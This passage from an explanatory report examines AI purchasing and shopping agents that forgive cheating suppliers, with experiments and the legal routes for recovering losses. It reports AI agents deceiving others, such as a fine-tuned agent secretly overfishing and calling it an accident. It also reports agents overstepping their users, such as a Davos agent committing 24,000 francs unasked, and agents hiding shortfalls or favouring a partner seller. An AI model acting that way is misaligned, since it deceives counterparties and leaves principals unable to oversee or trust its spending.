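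Training can change how long a model keeps trusting. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented documents about the people who use AI. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit others in another. Each copy then received $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return as much of it as they liked.

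When the record showed that the other player had exploited three earlier partners, both copies of the model sent nothing. When it showed ten such exchanges, the copy with the benign view of users sent $4.30, and the suspicious copy sent almost nothing. Nobody has a good explanation for why more evidence of cheating led the trusting copy to send more, but a tester who stopped at three exchanges would have passed the model. Kumar and colleagues caution that sending money isn't by itself proof of misplaced trust. The partner was also fictional and each decision was a single transfer, so the result is a reason for care in testing, but the $4.30 doesn't estimate what a principal would lose.

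The suspicious copy wrongly attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. An agent that suspicious would accuse most suppliers of bad faith over a torn pallet.

In the same study, an agent disguised a deliberate defection as an accident. Five agents shared a simulated lake, each told to maximise its own long-term income from fishing. In one run, a suspicious copy agreed to a limit of 10 tons a month but privately planned to take 12, because so small an excess could pass for a mistake. After the catch, it told the others that it hadn't meant to upset the balance. It did the same the next month, and the lake collapsed the month after that. None of the 15 groups that included a suspicious copy lasted the full 12 months, while all the groups of unmodified agents did. An AI agent working for the cafés' supplier could therefore come up with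 the faulty-scale excuse itself, without a dishonest employee suggesting it.

An apology does little to help the agent decide. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. The agents were told how the previous round had ended and could apologise before making their next moves. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being the victim and then went on defecting, even against an opponent that cooperated.

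In a second experiment, agents could attach compensation to an apology. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral didn't. So even an apology with compensation doesn't reliably signal better conduct. Compensation would still help the cafés, because a supplier that credits the €360 has repaid the loss even if it defects again.

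### Losses that principals overlook

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that a deployer who relies on complaints to detect exploitation would receive few. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, each with a budget of $100. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. In two parallel versions, each participant had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

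For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though the two averages may cover different goods.

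Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

The experiment measured the models' strength, not their forgiveness, and nobody had set up the agents to cheat one another. But a loss to a cheat can be just as hard to notice, such as 30 kilos missing from a plausible delivery, and it is harder to claim that a principal consented to a loss they never noticed. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so they may have been more charitable than the owner of a café chain would be.

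Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic found that these instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, on selling prices after adjusting for higher asking prices, or on what buyers paid. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Still, a deployer that offers principals a way to make the agent stricter should check that it changes what the agent does.

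### A test that a deployer can run

A deployer can measure exploitation more directly than most of these experiments do, because it controls the agent and can stage defections whose cause it knows. It should give the agent the same instructions, records and tools in the test as in service, since an agent without its usual delivery log will fail for a different reason.

The first part uses the method of Ufeoshi and colleagues. The tester fixes the history, runs the agent from that point many times, and records its next move each time. One history might contain a year of full deliveries followed by one that is 30 kilos short. Others might contain three or ten short deliveries in a row, since Qwen3-32B passed at three and failed at ten. The agent's forgiveness rate for a history is the share of runs in which it pays in full and reorders.

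Each history needs two versions, one in which the latest shortfall was accidental and one in which it was deliberate. The supplier should give the same excuse, word for word, in both. The versions differ in the evidence the agent can obtain if it asks, such as the carrier's damage report or the weight recorded at the warehouse gate. If no such evidence exists, the agent can only guess from the pattern of deliveries, so the tester should count those cases separately.

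In the second part, the counterparty chooses for itself when to cheat and keeps the proceeds. Language models can play this role thousands of times at little cost. A smaller number of people playing for real money should take part too, because people may feel less guilt towards a machine than towards the human it represents, and a model playing the supplier may not reproduce that. The tester then varies what the counterparty knows:

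| What the counterparty knows | What a higher loss than in the row above would indicate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the buyer | (starting point) |
| The buyer is an AI agent | People treat a machine worse than an unknown buyer |
| How the agent handled its last twenty shortfalls | Suppliers can learn to exploit it from experience |
| The agent's exact rules | The agent depends on secrecy for its protection |

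Both stages need honest suppliers, because without them the harshest agent would always score best. The tester records how many deliberate shortfalls the agent forgives and how many accidents it disputes, and converts both into euros.

Suppose a test covers 1,000 deliveries, of which 50 are short by accident and 50 on purpose. As in the earlier example, forgiving a deliberate shortage costs €360 and a needless quarrel costs €1,500. The results for the last agent are invented to show how the scoring works.

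| Agent | Deliberate shortfalls forgiven | Accidents disputed | Loss from these mistakes, per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgives everything | 50 | 0 | €18 |
| Forgives a third of shortfalls at random | 17 | 33 | €56 |
| Forgives nothing | 0 | 50 | €75 |
| Asks for evidence first | 10 | 5 | €11 |

The agent that forgives everything does reasonably well here only because the number of cheats is fixed. If suppliers that know its rules cheat on 200 deliveries instead of 50, its loss rises to €72 per delivery. The tester needs both counts because the loss figure alone wouldn't show that the agent that forgives at random can't tell a cheat from an accident. In real trade, accidents and cheats won't be equally common, so the deployer should weight the results by how often each occurs among its customers' suppliers.

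A tester can separate losses caused by forgiveness from those caused by other weaknesses by running the same suppliers against an otherwise identical agent that never forgives. If both versions overpay for coffee, the agent bargains badly. If only the forgiving version's losses grow as suppliers learn how it behaves, it forgives too often.

Ten runs are too few. To detect a rise in cheating from 20% to 30% of suppliers with reasonable reliability, a tester needs about 290 suppliers at each level of knowledge. Counting deliveries instead of suppliers would exaggerate the evidence, because one persistent cheat can account for dozens of deliveries. A purchasing agent makes enough similar deals to make such a test practical, but for an agent acting for a state, the tester would have to simulate crises. The deployer should also repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, and report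 the largest single loss alongside the average.

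## Recovering the loss from the party that exploited the agent

Suppose nobody tested the cafés' agent, and the accountant now wants the €3,600 back from the supplier. The supplier's best defence is that the cafés accepted every delivery, paid every invoice and kept ordering. The cafés will reply that the agent did all this without asking anyone.

A consumer can have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Say a woman asks her shopping assistant to furnish a dining room, and it orders six chairs at €80 each. Five arrive, and the shop promises the sixth is on its way, but it never comes. The assistant marks the order as complete and buys a €300 table from the same shop, which she would never have done herself.

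### Whose act the payment was

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The rule covers both forming and performing contracts, so it applies to the agent's orders and payments.

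The user does not need to know what the system is doing. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify who is most strongly linked to an action, such as who deploys the system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits. In the café case, the company behind the purchasing service has more control over the agent's patience than the cafés do. But the cafés use the agent to buy their own coffee, and the drafters expected people to contract through systems that they can barely influence and that others run. The payments are therefore almost certainly the cafés' own. The Model Law leaves any claim against that company to other law.

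A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and the UN General Assembly has only recommended that states consider this one. Some older statutes already uphold contracts that software makes, including section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) and section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The cafés could not escape their orders in either country merely because no human had reviewed them.

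Attribution makes the payment the cafés' act, but the supplier still delivered only 470 kilos instead of 500. Attribution also works against the supplier. Under Article 10, a party that breaks a contract cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. The supplier would still owe the missing coffee even if its sales agent had made up the story about the faulty scale by itself.

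### Disowning an unexpected act

Article 8 of the Model Law contains an exception. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The article is optional even for states that adopt the rest of the Model Law, and the parties can contract out of it.

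The first condition is objective, so the cafés cannot meet it just by saying they were surprised. Relevant circumstances include the type of transaction, trade practice and any information the cafés had about the agent's design. According to UNCITRAL, such information need not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it. An action can be unexpected even when the agent works exactly as designed, so the developer's intention to build a patient model doesn't determine whether the condition is met.

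| How the agent came to pay | Could the cafés reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known that they didn't? |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer had said plainly that the agent forgives repeated shortfalls | Yes, so the exception fails | Makes no difference |
| Only a technical document described its patience | Arguable | Arguable |
| Nobody had disclosed its patience | Yes for one mishap, doubtful for ten in a row | Probably, if the supplier needed a new lie every week |
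| A fault made it pay ten times the invoice | No | Yes |

Forgiveness that was designed and disclosed will therefore rarely count as unexpected. Disclosure also weakens the second condition, because a supplier that has read about the agent's patience can claim it assumed the cafés had read about it too. The cafés' best argument is that the agent forgave more than purchasing managers usually do. Managers commonly overlook one torn pallet, but hardly any would pay in full for ten short deliveries in ten weeks.

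Even that argument may fail. One meaning of "unexpected" suggested during the drafting was an outcome that would have kept the party from making the contract or led it to insist on fundamentally different terms. An overpayment of 6% hardly meets that standard. If the cafés did succeed, the supplier would only lose the right to rely on the agent's conduct, and the cafés would still need a separate ground for demanding the money.

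The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts legal reforms, has proposed a rule that protects consumers more. Article 22 of its model rules on digital assistants limits when an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, as the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains. The institute's fellows adopted the model rules in April 2025, but the rules are not binding. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether it is fair for traders to bear the consequences when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and a European Commission official warned that some of the provisions may go too far.

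The woman with five chairs could argue that no reasonable person expects an assistant to reward a shop that has just failed to deliver. She would have a good case if the supplier had advertised the assistant as careful with her money, but she would find it much harder to disown the table if the supplier had explained during set-up that the assistant gives shops a second chance. She doesn't need Article 22 for the missing chair, because the shop already owes it to her.

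Businesses don't have to wait for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses that two firms could put into a framework contract. Their text is a working draft from May 2026, which the institute has not approved. It contains three alternative definitions of an unexpected outcome:

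| An action is unexpected if it | Application to the ten short deliveries |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Helps only if the contract itself limits what the agent may accept |
| is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Leads back to the argument about degree |
| deviates from parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Covers the third forgiven shortfall if the cafés had set a maximum of two |

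The third definition would suit the cafés best, because they could prove their case from the agent's settings, but it would not help a café chain that never set a limit.

The draft also has four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the outcome does not bind the user. In another, the user may object, but the objection takes effect only if the other party agrees, which is little use against a cheat. The other two require prompt notice, and one expressly keeps the user bound if notice is late. An accountant who discovers ten weeks of shortfalls at once would probably be too late for most of these options. If the cafés want this protection, the agent has to report each shortfall when it happens, including any it forgives.

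### Mistake and unconscionable conduct

The cafés might argue instead that they paid by mistake. The leading case on mistakes between programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on a platform that Quoine ran. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for moments when the platform had almost no other orders. Quoine then failed to update its systems, few other orders remained, and the platform automatically bought ether for two other customers at the best available price, which was B2C2's, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the 13 trades, and B2C2 sued.

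Quoine lost because its own terms called a completed trade "irreversible" and the majority found no mistake that could undo the trades. Under the common law rule the court applied, a mistake voids a contract only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. Singapore also recognises a rule in equity, a body of law that can soften strict legal rights. That rule can apply when the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

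Programs don't know anything in the sense these rules require, so the majority looked at what the programmers knew. The test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of this. Anything the programmer learned after writing the program also counts, up to the moment the contract was made. Someone who notices that a program is profiting from other people's mistakes, and leaves it running for that reason, can't defend themselves by showing that it was designed innocently.

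The cafés' harder problem is that their agent was mistaken about the circumstances, not about a term. It had the price and quantity right but was wrong about why the coffee was missing. The Quoine customers had the same difficulty because they had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly. The Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether the rule in equity could ever cover such a mistake, so a Singapore buyer can argue that it does but has no precedent to rely on.

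The programmer test also fits language models badly. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. But a supplier's agent built on a language model may invent an excuse that nobody who worked on it had thought of. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, argue that relying on the programmer's state of mind becomes increasingly strained with such systems. The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood from the circumstances. That test works equally well whether a person, a simple program or a language model made the deal.

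Cheong and Zou look to unconscionability for an alternative. The doctrine lets a court undo a transaction in which one party exploited another's serious weakness, but its present form offers the cafés little:

| Country | Weakness the claimant must show | What the other party must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A special disadvantage that seriously affects the ability to judge one's own interests | Knowingly exploited it |
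| England | A serious disadvantage | Exploited it in a morally culpable way, with an oppressive result |
| Singapore | A grave physical, mental or emotional infirmity | Exploited an infirmity that was or should have been evident |

A company with a gullible purchasing agent doesn't obviously fit any of these. Australian courts have insisted that unequal bargaining power alone is not a special disadvantage, and a café chain could have hired a person to check the deliveries. A frail consumer who depends on an AI assistant has a stronger claim, but it rests on her own frailty rather than the software's flaws.

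Another difficulty is that the doctrine usually concerns how someone obtained a contract, and the coffee contract was fair when the parties made it. Some Australian judges have suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even if obtaining it was not, which would cover a supplier that kept €3,600. Other lawyers object that the exploitation must happen when the transaction is made.

Cheong and Zou therefore place more hope in statutes. The Australian Consumer Law can cover a "system of conduct", so a claimant can point to a pattern of behaviour as well as a single deal. A supplier that sought out forgiving agents and sent short deliveries to hundreds of their principals would be a plausible target. In the United States, courts applying section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code can weigh unfair process and unfair terms together, so that more of one makes up for less of the other.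 But that section concerns contracts that were unconscionable when made, so it suits a consumer whose agent accepted outrageous terms better than a buyer who had a fair contract but is missing coffee.

### Breach of contract and hard bargaining

The cafés can claim for the missing coffee without any of these doctrines, because the supplier broke its contract. The usual remedy is to put the buyer in the position it would have been in with full delivery. For each shortfall, that means at least the €360 the cafés paid for undelivered coffee. If they had to buy the missing 30 kilos elsewhere at €14 a kilo, their loss is €420.

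The agent can also usually claim the price of the missing coffee without knowing whether the shortfall was accidental or deliberate, which is the question that makes it so hard to decide whether to forgive or retaliate. A seller that promised 500 kilos owes 500 kilos even if a pallet tore, so the agent can ask for a credit after every short delivery without accusing anyone of lying.

If the supplier lied, the buyer's claim can be stronger, since fraud may give the buyer further remedies and can let it undo a concession it made because of the lie. In *Renault UK v Fleetpro* (2007), an English judge accepted that, in principle, a fraudulent misrepresentation can be made to a machine acting for the claimant, rejecting an argument the supplier might make that nobody can deceive a machine.

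Losses from bargaining are different, because the law generally lets people make bad deals.

| What the supplier does | The cafés' claim |
|---|---|
| Delivers 470 kilos and charges for 500 | €360 for breach, whatever the cause |
| Does so deliberately and lies about it | The same, and possibly remedies for fraud |
| Offers coffee at €14 when others charge €12, and the agent agrees | None |
| Refuses to renew the contract below €14 | None |
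| Threatens in mid-contract to stop deliveries unless the agent agrees to €14 | Perhaps, if a court finds economic duress |
| Persuades the agent to change the contract to 470 kilos for the same price | None for later deliveries, unless it used a lie or improper pressure |

The price gaps in Anthropic's employee market, where people with the weaker model did worse, would count as the result of lawful bargaining. In the last row of the table, a supplier that has got away with short deliveries asks the agent to amend the contract to match. A patient agent may see this as a sensible way to end the misunderstandings. If it agrees, each later delivery of 470 kilos would fully meet the contract. Permission to overlook a shortfall should therefore not automatically include permission to amend the contract.

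### Forgiving without giving up the claim

The supplier's strongest remaining defence is waiver, which means voluntarily giving up a known right. A single invoice paid in full is weak evidence that the cafés meant to give up a right, but the evidence is much stronger after ten payments without a complaint. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the way the parties have carried out a contract can help to show a waiver.

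The drafters of the Model Law considered a rule on whose knowledge and intention count when an agent forgives, but left the question to judges. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it put the system to use. If a judge took up that suggestion, a café chain that had told its agent to ignore shortfalls below 10% would look as if it had meant to give up those claims. A chain that did not know its agent was forgiving would have a stronger argument that it had not. Choosing a forgiving setting can therefore cost a principal more than one would expect from the forgiveness rate, unless the setting makes clear that the agent may keep trading but may not release any claims.

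A buyer can also lose a claim by staying silent, even if it never waived it. Under section 2-607 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that has accepted goods must notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the breach, or lose every remedy for it. Article 39 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which governs many sales between businesses in different countries, has a similar rule, normally with an outer limit of two years. The supplier's admission that a delivery was short may not be enough, because it doesn't tell the supplier that the buyer objects.

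A seller that knew of a defect and concealed it cannot use the convention's notice rule against the buyer. The coffee supplier, however, admitted that each delivery was short and lied only about the cause, so the cafés could not be sure of this protection. Consumers in the European Union have more time. The seller is liable for at least two years for faults that existed on delivery, including a wrong quantity, although a member state may require the buyer to report a fault within a set period of at least two months after discovering it.

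These problems arise when an agent forgives silently, but it can forgive a short delivery and still reserve the claim in writing: "We are paying this invoice and reordering, but we do not accept 470 kilos as full delivery and reserve our claim for €360." Section 1-308 of the Uniform Commercial Code generally protects a party that performs under such a reservation. The message also gives the supplier notice and makes it hard to argue that the cafés waived their claim. It is polite enough to send to a supplier whose pallet really did tear. If the cafés have already waived full delivery for the future, they can usually withdraw the waiver by giving reasonable notice, unless the supplier has relied on it in a way that would make withdrawing it unjust.

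Recovering the money also changes how much forgiveness is safe. With the payoffs used earlier, a supplier that cheats a cooperating buyer gets 5, compared with 3 for honest delivery. If it expects to return the extra 2 in half of cases, cheating is worth 4 on average. The highest forgiveness rate that is safe against both the alternating supplier and the one that cheats every week then rises from 1/3 to 2/3. This calculation ignores errors, assumes long dealings, and treats repayment as a correction rather than retaliation. Even so, it suggests that an agent that reliably asks for its money back can be much more patient in other ways.

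A lawsuit is a poor way to reach that one-half, because legal costs can easily exceed €3,600. Deducting the money from a later invoice is cheaper. Under section 2-717 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that notifies the seller may deduct its damages from the price still due under the same contract. If every weekly order is a separate contract, deducting one order's damages from another's invoice may itself be a breach, so the cafés should have a framework contract that allows such deductions.

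### Reversing the payment

A buyer may also be able to dispute the payment with its bank or card company instead of pursuing the seller. US rules distinguish unauthorised payments from payments for goods that never arrived.

| Method of payment in the US | "I never authorised it" | "I didn't get what I paid for" |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's credit card (Regulation Z) | Liability of at most $50, but only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit | The cardholder can dispute it as a billing error |
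| Consumer's debit card (Regulation E) | Protection only if the person who made the transfer had no actual authority and the consumer got no benefit | No equivalent right; the card network's rules may help |
| Business bank transfer (UCC Article 4A) | Fails if the business authorised the transfer or agency law binds it | Mainly a matter between buyer and seller |

A principal that connected an agent to its account will seldom succeed on the first ground. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives another person access to her account generally bears that person's transfers, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop them. The rule was written for people, so it is not certain that it covers software. But a consumer who set up a shopping assistant to pay for things gave it actual authority to do so. Under Article 4A, a transfer can also bind a business if the bank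 properly followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure, which an agent using valid credentials would normally pass.

The second ground is much more promising for an American who paid by credit card and received only five chairs. Regulation Z's definition of a billing error includes goods not delivered as agreed to the consumer "or the consumer's designated agent", and the official commentary gives delivery of the wrong quantity as an example. She must send written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. An assistant that accepts the shop's assurances for three months would let her right to dispute the charge expire, so it should either dispute the charge in time or tell her about the missing chair.

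Card networks also have chargeback procedures, which let a bank reverse a credit or debit card payment for goods that did not arrive or did not match their description. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give shopping agents their own payment credentials, tied to the cardholder's permission. A clear record of that permission would help a customer whose agent exceeded it. But if a forgiving agent used poor judgement while staying within its limits, the record would make it harder for her to deny that she authorized the purchase.

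Retailers can also exclude the first ground in their contracts. Target's terms of March 2026 treat purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. Such a term would make it hard to disown the table, and would override Article 8 of the Model Law if the parties had validly agreed to it. It wouldn't excuse a shop from delivering the sixth chair. In the European Union, rules against unfair terms in consumer contracts may also limit what a shop can impose. A consumer there can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so she could return the table without proving anything about her assistant, provided that she learns of the order in time.

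## Shifting the loss to the developer or deployer

By the time the accountant finds the missing €3,600, the supplier may be bankrupt or gone. The cafés would then turn to the deployer that sold them the purchasing service and the developer that trained the model, since both had more influence than the cafés over how patient the agent was. But the payments are legally the cafés' own, and the contracts that come with AI agents do little to shift the loss.

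### Providers' contracts

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users "responsible for actions [its agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with their bank or payment provider. A user who overlooks ten deliveries with missing items has arguably failed to meet these obligations.

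Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". They also exclude Anthropic's liability for every kind of damage as far as the law allows, and cap any liability that remains.

Businesses get slightly more protection. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" but promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. Neither side is liable for the other's lost profits, and other losses are capped unless the company at fault was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a separate cap for business features still in testing. The table applies these caps to a customer that has paid $50 a month for a year.

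| Terms | Cap on the provider's liability | At $50 a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | Fees of the past 12 months | $600 |
| Anthropic, consumers | Fees of the past 6 months or $100, whichever is more | $300 |
| Anthropic, business features in testing | Fees of the past 12 months or $1,000, whichever is less | $600 |

A cap of 12 months' fees is typical of the major providers, according to Reworked.

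The café chain has a contract only with the deployer, not the developer, and the deployer has a strong incentive to write similar limits into its own terms. If the purchasing service costs €100 a month and the deployer caps its liability at a year's fees, the cafés can recover at most €1,200. The deployer can try to pass its liability on to the developer, but a single cap in their contract covers the losses of all the deployer's customers together. If 500 customers each lose €3,600, the losses total €1.8 million, but a deployer that spends €200,000 a year on the model could recover at most that amount.

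Suing the developer directly may not help either. OpenAI's business customers agree to cover its costs when a third party brings a claim over an application they built. If the cafés sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could demand reimbursement from the deployer.

Such limits are reasonable insofar as a provider charges much the same fee for agents that make small and large purchases, and can't see how much money each customer has entrusted to the agent. That justifies limiting the size of a claim, but not making the customer bear losses caused by a disposition that the provider chose and never mentioned. In the United Kingdom, a disclaimer between businesses may have to pass the "reasonableness test" of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, and EM Law (2026) advises that it must be highly specific to do so. A clause about AI "errors" might not cover an agent's patience if the developer designed the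 agent to be patient, since its patience would then not be an error.

For a buyer, the most useful part of these contracts is the promise that the agent will work as documented. If the deployer's documentation states that the agent forgives at most two shortfalls per supplier and reports each one, the deployer breaches the contract when the agent silently forgives ten. The cafés should ask for such a statement before they sign. Without one, they have to look for a claim in the general law.

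### Faulty services, careless design and defective products

European Union Directive 2019/770 gives consumers rights against the provider of a digital service, and the contract can't take those rights away. The service must have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. The woman whose shopping assistant accepted five chairs instead of six could argue that a normal assistant would have told her about the missing one. A warning in the terms of service wouldn't defeat her claim, because a departure from the normal standard is valid only if the provider specifically informs her of it and she expressly and separately accepts it. If the service is supplied over time, the provider also has to prove that it worked properly while the contract ran.

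But if most shopping assistants are equally patient, patience is normal and she may have no claim. Even if she wins, the directive entitles her only to a corrected assistant, a lower subscription fee or an end to the contract. It leaves compensation for the €80 chair to national law. The café chain can't use the directive because it isn't a consumer.

Businesses, too, can sue for negligence. The cafés would have to show that the developer or deployer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Foreseeability is often a difficult question for AI because, as Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI*, a developer can't predict which particular error a model will make in response to a new input. It should cause little trouble here, because a developer can predict that someone will exploit an agent that forgives everything, and can test for this before release.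 Yao also points to California's AB 316, which bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

The greater obstacle is that the cafés' loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for such losses. Judges fear that a single careless act could otherwise expose a company to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health and property, among other things, but not wealth as such. In the United States, the economic loss rule generally limits a disappointed buyer to claims under its contract, with exceptions that vary by state. French law has no general bar on negligence claims for purely financial loss.

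English law makes an exception when one party has assumed responsibility for a task and the other has relied on it. A deployer that advertises its agent as a replacement for a purchasing manager comes close to assuming that responsibility. But a disclaimer may defeat the exception. In the leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a careless credit reference could create liability, but the bank escaped because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Providers' terms contain much the same disclaimer, although the reasonableness test now applies to it.

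Product liability has the advantage that a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Damage | Covered by Directive 2024/2853? |
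|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| Money paid for coffee or a chair that never arrived | No |

The directive therefore helps neither the cafés nor the woman. American courts are also beginning to treat AI systems as products. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. Because that case concerned self-harm, it does not remove the economic loss rule, and product liability remains almost no use to the ordinary victim of an over-forgiving agent.

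### A duty of loyalty

A human purchasing manager who paid for missing coffee ten times without telling anyone might be liable under agency law, which governs agents who act on behalf of others, called principals. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a courier and spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the principal $50.

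Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit even in situations their instructions don't cover. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent's user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

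Software can't pay damages or be deterred by the threat of liability. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore advise against applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. Developers can restrict the interfaces that connect an agent to other systems, and can make loyalty part of its training, which Desai and Riedl find lacks it. In the café case, the payment system could refuse to pay for more coffee than the warehouse scale had recorded, however patient the model was. This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss when a company ignores it.

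*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes that developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare, should have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. It argues that disclosure alone isn't enough, because users can't see the options an agent passed over and may have no alternative if they dislike the terms. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft when the paper was written in August.

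The strength of a claim for breach of a duty of loyalty would depend on why the agent was forgiving. The cafés would have a strong claim if the deployer earned a commission from the coffee supplier and kept the agent patient to protect that income. Their claim would be weak if the developer had underestimated how many suppliers cheat, which is careless but not disloyal. It would be somewhere in between if the developer had made its model patient for the good of its customers as a group. That developer took nothing from the cafés for itself, but it traded their interests against other people's without their consent.

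*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, raises the more fundamental objection that an AI agent can't give any one party undivided loyalty because it must constantly balance competing rules from several. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third adds its own instructions, and the user comes last. It argues that forcing the agent to obey the user alone would remove its safeguards and produce an "AI henchman" that carries out harmful or illegal orders. The paper adds that providers can narrow fiduciary duties (the special duties owed by someone trusted to act for another) through their terms of service.

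This objection to calling the model loyal is sound, but it is weaker against holding a company responsible for the model. A human lawyer also follows rules that the client didn't choose, such as the duty not to mislead a court, and still owes the client loyalty within them. The anonymous position paper concludes that only the company providing the service is a plausible candidate for the legal agent, with full responsibility for what the AI does. Desai and Riedl also reject a direct transplant of agency law, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The remaining dispute is whether training for loyalty can achieve much while the provider's own interests also shape the agent. For forgiveness, the provider can at least separate a general habit of giving suppliers another chance from the rules that protect outsiders from harm, which the user shouldn't be able to remove.

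Agency law also requires a human agent to keep the principal informed of relevant facts, a more modest duty that would help the cafés more. An AI agent can do this no matter how many companies shaped it, because telling the cafés about a short delivery doesn't conflict with any reasonable safety rule. If the agent had reported each shortfall, the cafés could have stopped the payments after the second week.

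Yao instead divides responsibility according to how the user and the AI worked together. When a person controls each step and uses the system as a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. When the system changes its own goals without checking with the user, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic" of his own and draws on strict product liability. Collaboration falls between these two cases, with the user setting the goal and the agent choosing the means. Here Yao borrows from the rules on independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work, and from those on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.

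One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that much, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or a route the agent chose and never presented to him, and the interaction log should make this clear.

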